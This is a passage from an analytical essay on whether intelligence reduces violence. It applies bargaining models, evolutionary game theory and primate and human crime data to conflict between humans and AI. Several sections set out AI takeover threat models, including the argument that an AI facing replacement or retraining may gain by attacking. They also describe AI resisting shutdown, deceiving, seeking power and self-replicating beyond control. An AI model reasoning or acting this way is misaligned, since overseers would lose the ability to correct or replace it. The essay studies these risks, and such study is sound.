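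None of this shows that training will produce safe goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that, partly because language models understand morality well. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. But this is one answer in a chat, and as with Pinker's machine at the dam, a system can know what people would object to without caring. The counting argument also keeps some force wherever training leaves a system's goals unsettled. We need experiments to measure how much training leaves unsettled, because it can't be derived from a theorem about shuffled rewards.

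### Why rational agents usually have a better choice than war

Two agents that both want everything might still not fight over it. War destroys things, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon formalized this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and researchers now apply his model to AI.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and fighting destroys 10 of value for each side. From war, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both of them. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the total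 value the war would destroy.

The model assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. It doesn't assume that they like each other, so it gives a reason to expect less violence from good reasoners even if they aren't kind. It also shows why "they fought because they expected to gain" is a poor explanation of a war, since A would gain 50 by fighting but could have had 60 by negotiating.

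### How bargains fail

Private information is one obstacle to a settlement. If both sides are too optimistic about winning, the bargaining range shrinks. With the costs above, it vanishes once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. For example, if A puts its chance at 80% and B puts its own at 50%, A wants at least 70 and B wants at least 40. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to share.

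Fully rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds, but Fearon argues that a motive to bluff keeps the side that knows more from simply telling the other. Suppose A knows the odds but not how bad B considers a war. There is an 80% chance that B puts the harm of war at 30 and would settle for 10, and a 20% chance that B puts it at only 10 and would hold out for 30. If A demands 70, B will certainly accept. If A demands 90, it has an 80% chance of getting 90 and a 20% chance of a war worth 50 to it, which averages 82. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 20% risk of war. A B that would hold out for 30 can't prevent this just by saying so, because a B that would settle for 10 would say the same thing to get a better offer.

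Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. The Tsar's advisers thought Japan too weak to dare attack, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for their own army. But they had no good way to share this information, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

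Stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes both want, are another possible obstacle. Fearon finds this less convincing, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery helps only if the loser accepts the result, which depends on whether the parties can commit to honoring it.

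Fearon illustrates the inability to commit with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repetition can sustain cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because the victim can't retaliate in a later round. For A and B, with costs of 10 each, no peaceful split is stable if attacking first instead of second improves A's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that pure cases of this problem are common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they didn't reason quite like this.

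The model is better for identifying what a war requires than for predicting one. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. We should not expect the model to predict a conflict between people and machines any more precisely.

### A rival that is about to grow stronger

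The most important commitment problem for AI arises when power shifts. Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 100 in every period, and the discount factor is 0.9, so 100 next period is worth 90 now. Owning the whole prize forever is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Each side loses 10 by fighting a war, and the winner owns the prize forever. Side A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.95 from the next period on.

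If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, A can give it at most the entire 100 today. In the next period A could expect 0.95 × 1,000 − 10 = 940 from a war, so it would fight rather than leave B more than 60. That 60 is worth 54 today, so B gets at most 154 by waiting. In Fearon's own version, A makes all the demands and B gets only 136.

So B attacks, even though both would do better by splitting the prize 60–40 forever. A would then get 600 and B 400, compared with the 590 and 390 they can expect from war. But nothing would hold A to that bargain once it could get 940 by breaking it, even if A is sincere today. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears that A will attack.

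A smaller shift would be enough, since with these numbers B does better by attacking if A's chance of winning is about to rise above roughly 0.69. If it were about to rise only to 0.65, A could still offer B enough to make waiting worthwhile. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as the final balance of power. Fearon also notes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. He thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian power before 1914 made them more willing to risk war, although it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

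### Humans and AI as rising and declining powers

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats AI as A and humanity as B. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, and assumes that its goals conflict with ours. Its chance of winning a conflict could rise steeply, because more computing power improves AI, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. Humans who foresaw this might strike while they still could, and the AI might expect that and strike first.

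Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off switch has less bargaining power next time, and an AI that humans allow to improve itself a little becomes stronger. Fearon describes the same problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more.

The roles can also be reversed. Suppose an AI system learns that its developers will soon replace it or have much better tools for controlling it. Humanity is then the rising power, and the system's best chance of getting its way may be now. If waiting would bring it nothing, then in the example above it would gain by fighting at any chance of victory greater than 1%, because a 1% chance of winning 1,000 is worth 10, which equals the loss from fighting. So even a weak system that would probably lose could be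 dangerous. But this argument applies only to a system that cares about what happens long after its replacement. A system that only wanted to finish its current task would have little reason to fight.

Goldstein also expects AI and humans to disagree about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure its chance of winning a war, and no such war has ever happened. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile and put humanity's chance of winning at 100%. A war with AI might also be harder to contain than one between humans. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would share fewer such boundaries. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully and capping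 how quickly they increase, which in the model would keep the odds clear and the shifts in power small.

### Which causes of war would capability remove?

If the problem is bluffing and broken promises, smarter agents might solve it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine this possibility for conflicts between AGIs in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They call a conflict costly if there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. In one post of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's classification of the causes and adds miscoordination.

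Machines might be able to do things that states can't. An AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, to prove how strong it was and which promises bound it. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the two sides could make copies that inspected each other and sent back only the information needed for a deal. They could also build a successor together whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Japan had none of these options in 1904. In principle, greater capability could remove much of the conflict that comes from private information and an inability to commit.

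Clifton gives several reasons why it might not do so in practice. An AGI could become able to start a destructive conflict well before it can redesign itself or see how another machine makes decisions. An AGI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. And some systems may be so complicated that the only way to find out what they would fight over is to run simulations of them that take a lot of computing power.

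Even perfectly honest agents could fail to coordinate. In the game of Chicken, which is close to the hawk–dove game that biologists use, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each throws away the steering wheel because the other will probably swerve, they crash. Agents that can make binding commitments can likewise commit to incompatible demands, and they may have to do so before they know what the other has committed to. Commitments with a fallback, such as "if our demands clash, let's use this other procedure", would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

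A partial improvement in capability could increase conflict. An agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and it will sometimes have to carry them out. So conflict won't necessarily fall steadily as agents become more capable, even if perfect negotiators would have almost no conflict.

Everything so far assumes that agents dislike the costs of war. A purely spiteful agent would count the other side's losses as gains, and an unforgiving one might prefer endless punishment to a compromise. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder forms would still narrow the bargaining range, even between excellent reasoners. In the example with the prize of 100, suppose A counted each unit of B's war costs as a gain of half a unit. B's cost of 10 would then be worth 5 to A, and A's effective cost of war would fall from 10 to 5. Developers might produce spite by accident if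 they reward systems for beating opponents instead of doing well, because hurting a rival then improves the score.

### Could trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein look for a solution in law. They model humans and AGI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, multiplied by a thousand, with attack as the selfish move. Each player gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

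The reasoning behind these numbers starts with a company that owns an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%. The company would prefer an overlap of 80%, so it has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the system. The system couldn't pursue its present goals after either, so it has a reason to resist. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

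A legal right not to be deleted could help, but it is a fragile remedy. Suppose that with this right, human control is worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. The AI would then rather obey than attack, and humans would rather keep control than leave it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only that much to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 of it to prefer obeying, so humans would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI might also expect humans to repeal the right when it became inconvenient.

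Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans could then, for example, sell computing power to AIs and buy a cancer cure from them. Each exchange would leave both sides a little better off, and the gains from many years of trade could exceed anything an attack would bring. Trade could continue even if AIs were better than people at everything. An AI would still gain by paying humans to maintain its server farms if its own time were valuable enough on other work.

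Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both stable, so peace still depends on each side believing that the other will cooperate. The starting payoffs are assumptions, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and treating all of humanity as one player leaves out a great deal. Trade could also make the AI richer and stronger, which brings back the problem of the rising power. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the AI's rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people, but that would work only while humans could still enforce that condition.

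### When one side is much stronger

In all these models, peace depends on each side being able to hurt the other or having something the other wants. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with clashing goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. But being ignored is safe only if you aren't in the way. Goldstein remarks that models of war don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

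In Fearon's model, a much stronger side can get almost everything without fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, A would win a war with probability 0.999, and the war would do 0.1 of damage to A and 10 to B. A can expect 99.8 from fighting, so it would leave B at most 0.2 in a peaceful settlement. B would do worse by fighting than by giving up everything, so a rational B would surrender and nobody would get hurt. Measured by deaths, this would be a great success for peace, even though A got its way through coercion.

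Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it had no reason to cooperate. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked before humans could burn their own crops out of spite. It would also need so much time, energy and computing power that human help was worth nothing to it. They admit that trade could fail sooner if AI ran short of something that people need to live, such as energy. Keeping people alive would then take more resources than their work was worth, and an AI with no concern for them would have no reason to do it.

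## How evolution shaped aggression, and what selects AI systems

### Hawks and doves

Pinker traces the human wish to dominate to natural selection, which can produce violence even in animals that don't know why they attack. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives the example of lions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a male who kills another male's cubs can father his own sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, because the killers would leave more offspring. Infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths.

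But fights are dangerous, so selection doesn't favour fighting at every opportunity. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who founded evolutionary game theory in the early 1970s according to Miles's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, modelled this trade-off in the hawk–dove game. Two animals meet over a prize, such as a patch of food, worth 4 points, where points stand for extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injured hawk loses 10 points. A dove puts on a show of strength but runs if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 2 each.

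Suppose one animal in ten is a hawk. Hawks then average 3.3 points per meeting and doves 1.8, so hawks leave more offspring and their share grows. If seven in ten are hawks, they mostly meet each other and average −0.9, while doves average 0.6, so the hawks' share shrinks. Hawks and doves do equally well, at 1.2 points, when 40% of the animals are hawks, and the population returns to that share if it drifts. All the animals would do better in a population of only doves, where each would average 2. But a single hawk born there would average 4 points per meeting, and its descendants would spread.

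The stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, up to a maximum of 100%. With the prize still worth 4, it changes like this:

| Cost of an injury | Share of hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Total injury cost per 100 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 40 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 80 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 160 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 320 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 400 |
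| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

Halving the harm from an injury from 20 to 10 makes fights four times as common, so total damage doubles. Once the harm is no greater than the value of the prize, every animal fights every time.

If a robot could easily copy itself or restore itself from a backup, being destroyed might mean losing only an afternoon's memories. Such a robot would belong near the bottom of the table, and the model predicts that a population of them under the same kind of selection would fight constantly. This prediction follows from the assumptions of the game, and nobody has observed it.

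Suppose only the machine has backups, so an injury takes 1 point from the machine and 10 from the person. Whatever the person does, the machine does better by fighting. A person who knows this does better by giving way, which scores 0, than by fighting back, which scores −3 on average. There would be no fights, but the machine would get the prize every time. The machine might still have something to lose that a backup can't restore, such as its permission to operate.

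The game also assumes that winners multiply. A robot that wins a fight over a charging point has no offspring, and there will be more robots like it only if somebody builds them or it can copy itself.

### Are cleverer animals less violent?

The hawk–dove game doesn't depend on how clever the animals are, so the question needs evidence from real species. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. They found reports of animals killing their own kind in almost 40% of the species, and these killings made up 0.3% of all deaths on average. Such killing was frequent among primates, which have large brains for their size, but uncommon among bats, rabbits and whales, although some whales are also clever. Social and territorial species killed more than solitary and non-territorial ones. The researchers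 didn't test brain size, but in a chart reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), the most violent species is the meerkat, which isn't exceptionally clever. Other meerkats cause over 19% of meerkat deaths.

Gómez and colleagues used our position on the mammalian family tree to predict that people would cause 2% of human deaths, between six and seven times the average for mammals. They compared this with records from more than 600 human populations. Prehistoric bands and tribes came close to the prediction, most later historical periods were more violent, and modern states were less violent. Human brains can't have changed much over the last few thousand years, so these later changes in violence probably have other causes. The researchers point to political organisation, especially states that claim a monopoly on legitimate force.

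Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives and have brains of roughly similar size. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled decades of observations from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, 58 of which observers saw, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers had watched chimpanzees for much longer, which accounts for some of the gap but not most of it. About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims eight to one.

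Bonobos quarrel a great deal, despite their reputation as the peaceful apes. Maud Mouginot and colleagues, in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), followed individual males in three bonobo communities and two chimpanzee communities. Male bonobos were aggressive towards other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees were, and the difference remained when the researchers counted only physical contact such as hitting and biting. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive towards females. Which species is less violent depends on whether you count fights or killings, and on whether the victims are male or female.

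Minor fighting and killing are also only weakly linked across primates. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Species that killed adults in other groups also tended to kill adults in their own, with a correlation of 0.52. But the correlation between how often animals had minor fights within their group and whether they killed adults there was only 0.09. The data on killing show only whether anyone had ever seen a species do it, so long-studied species are more likely to be counted as killers. Even so, a low rate of everyday aggression is a poor guide to whether a species kills, and it would be risky to assume it is a better guide for machines.

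Some of these patterns fit the hawk–dove model. Observers have recorded infanticide in 65% of the primates in the study, but killings of adults from other groups in only 22% and from the same group in 19%. Infants can't fight back, so killing one carries less risk of injury. Researchers have also studied infanticide more systematically, which may explain part of the difference. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a 2016 case in which a male called Frank chased a mother into the undergrowth and came out holding her six-day-old son, whom he then partly ate. Attacking in a large gang also reduces the risk. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees on gorillas in the wild* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered the gorillas and killed infants.

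Intelligence can make such attacks easier. Majolo and colleagues note that killing an adult is more feasible if the attackers can cooperate, plan an ambush and judge how many of them they will need. They suspect that most other primates can't do this well and kill adults mainly when chance leaves a victim isolated. If so, greater intelligence could make a primate more dangerous without making it angrier.

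Cowl and Shultz tested the link between brain size and conflict directly in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, which compiled rates of conflict between females in 45 wild populations of 23 species. Chacma baboons were among the most quarrelsome, with up to 2.9 incidents an hour, according to the University of Manchester's *Bigger brains help social primates to make up after a fight*. Larger-brained species had more conflict overall, but they also tend to live in larger groups. Conflict between each pair of females was lower in larger groups and was unrelated to brain size. A baboon with 40 companions can have more quarrels in a day than one with ten and still quarrel less with each of them. The counts included giving way and moving aside, so they measure social friction more than violence.

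Intelligence doesn't seem to explain how often male primates gang up either. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) compared 86 groups from 38 species and found no evolutionary link between the two.

This evidence doesn't support a general rule that smarter animals are either gentler or more aggressive. It also can't show the effect of intelligence alone, because the same process of selection shaped both intelligence and temperament in every smart animal.

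### How humans became calm and dangerous

Miles writes that humans are in general thousands of times less violent than other primates. This is hard to reconcile with Gómez and colleagues' estimate that 2% of human deaths are caused by other humans, which is about the same as their figure for the ancestor of all apes. Wrangham's distinction between reactive and instrumental aggression helps explain why impressions differ so much. Reactive aggression is rare enough in humans that several hundred strangers can stand pressed together in a rush-hour train without a fight, which would be hard to arrange with chimpanzees. Some of the same people may still engage in instrumental aggression, such as planning air strikes.

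Wrangham claims that humans are unusually low in reactive aggression and unusually high in instrumental aggression. He proposes that our reactive aggression is low because we domesticated ourselves. Once our ancestors had enough language to conspire, a group of weaker men could agree to kill a bully whom none of them could have faced alone. Over roughly the last 300,000 years, such executions would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men before they had more children. On this account, humans became calmer through planned killing, so the ability to plan it had to persist in the executioners' calmer descendants.

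Part of the evidence that humans evolved to be less aggressive comes from anatomy. Compared with earlier humans, we have smaller faces and teeth, and men and women differ less in build. Domesticated animals often differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes from a farm population, and some of the descendants developed floppy ears and patchy coats, although nobody had selected for either. Supporters take this as a sign that tameness brings a set of physical changes with it, in which case the changes in the human skull would be evidence that we became tamer.

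Kathryn Lord and colleagues, in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), dispute that package of side effects. They traced the foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting animals for decades, and found that some of the supposed side effects had appeared before the Soviet experiment began. Human faces and teeth could also have shrunk because people began to cook their food, and we can't tell from bones how often a band executed its bullies. Bonobos were another favourite example of self-domestication, but males were found to fight each other more often than male chimpanzees do, which complicates the example. Bonobos may still have evolved to be less lethal. So the hypothesis remains plausible but hard to test. Wrangham's description of human aggression could be right even if this explanation of it is wrong.

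If it is right, it suggests a possible problem with selecting AI systems for good behaviour. Selection can remove visible bad temper without removing the ability to do harm calmly, and it may even favour individuals that wait to do harm until nobody can punish them.

### Does competition breed selfish machines?

Hendrycks argues that competition could select for aggression in AI, as it did in lions. Natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since companies build many models, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. AI could also evolve very fast, because software can go through many generations in the time it takes a person to grow up.

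Suppose two firms use AI agents to win contracts. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. It may rarely do so, but it has an advantage whenever breaking the law would be profitable and go unnoticed. Other firms see it winning and buy the same kind, so ruthless agents can become common even if no firm wants a ruthless one. Hendrycks expects the successful systems to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

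Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for any system that spreads at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An AI that takes over a clerk's job and leaves the clerk unemployed can count. Some of the behaviour he predicts, such as manipulation, could easily become instrumental aggression, but much of it would be harm through indifference.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too, since dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because people control which dogs reproduce, and a dog that bites a child usually isn't bred. The outcome of breeding depends on what the breeder wants, whereas the results that worry Hendrycks come from blind selection, in which survival and copying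 alone decide which traits spread.

Competition between AI companies doesn't make the selection of AI systems blind. Airlines have competed fiercely for decades, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich argue that customers and regulators could likewise reward safe AI, though they acknowledge that a general-purpose system can fail in many more ways than an aeroplane and that its own engineers don't fully understand how it works. Traditional breeders didn't understand genetics either. Their ignorance sometimes made crops dangerous, as when potatoes turned poisonous, but it didn't give those crops a drive to dominate.

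Miles makes a much more sweeping prediction than Hendrycks. He argues that only one species in more than a billion has escaped what he calls a world without compassion, so an AI built by imitating biology would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being compassionate. But the share of species that are compassionate doesn't give the probability that a machine will be, and language models learn from text written by humans, the one exception. Miles himself distinguishes between copying the products of evolution and copying the process, and his odds would apply, if at all, only to copying the process.

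### What selects AI systems in 2026

Training AI models resembles domestication. Engineers decide what to reward, keep the versions that score well and discard the rest. The comparison even holds for experiments in which AI systems improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version works better. This is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection because, as Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, humans wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

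In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels worry that this could change. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for milk and sheep for wool didn't make the animals better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that has let humans control other species.

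Boudry replies that after decades of work by programmers, chess computers far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that skill in one task needn't lead a system to try to escape. It shows less about general systems because, as Boudry and Friederich say, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. A system that understands it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. Boudry and Friederich object that it would have a reason to do so only if it already had selfish aims, so selection can't be the original source of those aims. But a language model could get them from the human writing it learned from, as the first section described. Boudry says that apparent deception and blackmail by language models come mostly from their skill at continuing a story. That may be so, but a model with access to someone's email can still send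 a real threat.

Customers also select models. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of Boudry's argument, notes that companies rush to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide or tries to break up a marriage, and that some users complain that models have become boringly safe. This creates strong pressure for models to treat their users well, but it is weaker evidence that they will treat everyone else well. The buyer of an AI negotiator, for example, may profit when it bullies the other side. Hendrycks also warns that a product can sell because it only appears useful, so even users may not be choosing what is good for them.

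Domestication means that humans choose which traits to select, and they can choose aggression. Breeders selected some fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals or strangers while remaining manageable for their owners. Boudry and Friederich add that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, and that these systems would be fully domesticated in the technical sense.

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and retrain it, which makes it harder to say who the breeder is. Müller and colleagues argue that selection by so many parties resembles an ecology more than animal breeding. A firm may select for docility, but a platform may then select the version that holds people's attention longest, and a criminal the version that is best at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that thousands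 of people with different aims bred dogs and medieval crops without any central plan, and that variety among breeders makes it less likely that all the results will converge on one selfish type. This is a fair objection to calling the process blind, but an attacker could still breed a vicious system and use it against someone.

Boudry and Friederich's account fits the main commercial models in 2026 better than Hendrycks's does. People still decide which versions to train, release and withdraw, and they mostly want them to be helpful. But Hendrycks's mechanism could operate even with people making these decisions, wherever harming outsiders is advantageous and goes unpunished. Models that suit their buyers would spread, and some buyers would want aggressive ones.

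### When nobody controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Such systems would copy themselves without permission and compete for computing power and money. Copying alone would not be enough for selection to shape them. The copies would also have to differ from one another, and those differences would have to persist over many generations. Most computer viruses spread without changing, so selection has little variation to act on.

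Software can evolve by blind selection. In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no human choosing the winners. Boudry recounts that parasites appeared, then parasites of the parasites, along with deception and arms races. These programs were far too simple to want anything, their makers kept them in a sealed environment, and a few lines of code are very different from a language model that needs expensive hardware to run. But Tierra is direct evidence that blind selection can produce hostile behaviour in machines without copying any animal's brain.

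Attempts to exterminate feral AI systems could select for ones that are harder to eliminate. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. A security program that deleted 99% of the escaped copies would leave the 1% that were hardest to find. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the team mainly recommends that humans keep absolute and centralised control over AI reproduction.

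Boudry supports measures against self-replicating AI but expects some to escape eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because virus writers and security companies have fought for decades without either side winning for good, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the escaped ones. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no equally clever defenders, whereas we would have domesticated AI on our side. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders staying loyal and roughly as capable as the attackers.

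An AI system that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily become aggressive immediately. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs descend from dogs bred to be friendly, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped model would likewise start with the temperament its developers gave it. How long that temperament lasted would depend on how quickly its copies changed and whether ruthlessness helped them survive.

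Boudry and Friederich think that an AI able to redesign itself would choose its improvements deliberately, much as a breeder does, because blind selection is slow and wasteful. The argument from evolution would then no longer apply, and the danger would depend on the goals the system started with.

### Building in maternal care

If developers can choose an AI's temperament, as breeders do with animals, they could aim for more than docility. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, proposes building in something like maternal instincts. In Rafizadeh's account of the idea, the AI would value human well-being as a mother values her child's, even though the child is far less capable.

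The proposal addresses a gap in the bargaining models, in which a side that can't make threats and has nothing to trade gets no protection. A newborn baby is in that position, yet most human mothers look after theirs. If an AI cared about people in this way, they wouldn't need to stay useful to it or strong enough to threaten it.

Evolution shows that such care is possible between very unequal minds, but not how to produce it in an AI. Selection favoured maternal care because children carry their mothers' genes, and an AI would have no such reason to care about us unless training supplied one. The instinct is also easy to misdirect. A cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise the chicks as their own. An AI could similarly learn to care about something that resembles human well-being in training, such as people saying that they are happy.

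Mothers are not gentle with everyone. A bear with cubs is more dangerous to a passing hiker than a bear without them, and females kill infants in 16% of the primate species that Majolo and colleagues studied. A machine that felt maternal only towards its owner could be dangerous to other people, so its care would have to extend to everyone. Even then, it might coerce people to protect them, as a good mother does when she carries a screaming toddler away from a busy road. Few people would object to that, but they might object if a machine did the same to adults.

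## Studies of people: whether intelligence goes with less violence

Studies of people come closer to isolating the effect of intelligence than comparisons between species do, because people who differ in intelligence still share much the same drives, whereas species also differ in temperament. Most of these studies find that more intelligent people commit less violence. The reasons are less clear, and they may not apply to a machine.

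### Convictions among 700,000 Swedish men

The largest study is Frisell, Pawitan and Långström's *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012). It matched the ability scores of 700,514 Swedish men, born between 1961 and 1975 and tested for conscription at about 18, with court records from 1973 to 2009. Violent crimes included assault, robbery, homicide, threats and coercion, but not sexual offences.

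The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, and men with at least one averaged 3.8. Men convicted of homicide scored no higher, with an average of 3.6.

The researchers used a probit model, which gives each man a position on a scale of risk and uses the bell curve to turn that position into a probability. Each extra point of ability moved a man 0.19 down the scale. A man with a 6.7% risk of a violent conviction, roughly the rate among the full brothers in the study, would be at −1.50. One extra point of ability would put him at −1.69, a risk of about 4.6%. Four extra points instead of one, the distance from the middle of the ability scale to the top, would put him at −2.26, a risk of about 1.2%.

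Adjusting for family income, town size and growing up with a single mother only moved the figure from −0.19 to −0.18, which suggests that poverty isn't why low scores and violence go together. But these measures are crude, since two families with the same income can differ greatly in how the parents treat their children.

### What a comparison of brothers can show

Comparing brothers removes much of this problem. If one brother scores 4 and the other scores 6, the difference can't come from anything they share completely, such as their parents' income or a violent neighbourhood. Frisell and colleagues therefore asked whether the lower-scoring brother was still more likely to have a violent conviction. He was, but the link was weaker:

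| | All men of this type | Within pairs of brothers | Expected within pairs from test error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full brothers** | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| **Half-brothers raised together** | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| **Half-brothers raised apart** | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

For the man with a 6.7% risk, the full brothers' figure of −0.10 means that one more point of ability goes with a risk of about 5.5% instead of 4.6%.

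The table needs its last column because test scores contain error. Suppose error, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep, accounts for 20% of the variation in scores. Full brothers have similar scores, so comparing them removes about half of the variation, but it doesn't remove the error, because one brother's bad night doesn't affect the other's score. Error then makes up about 39% of the remaining variation, so the link would look weaker within pairs even if family background had nothing to do with it.

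Among full brothers, the link between intelligence and violence weakened more than test error can explain. Something brothers share growing up, perhaps the way their parents raised them, probably accounts for part of the original link. But the link among full brothers is still about 70% as strong as it would be if only test error had weakened it, or about 60% if the test was more accurate.

Comparing brothers doesn't remove their differences in traits other than intelligence. Full brothers share only about half the genes that vary between people, so one may inherit more impulsiveness than the other. If the same genes also lower test scores, the impulsive brother will tend to do worse on the test and get into more fights, even if his intelligence has no effect on his behaviour. Frisell and colleagues say that their method can't rule this out.

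Court records also count only the people who get caught, so the study treats violent people who avoid charges as peaceful. The researchers think less able offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

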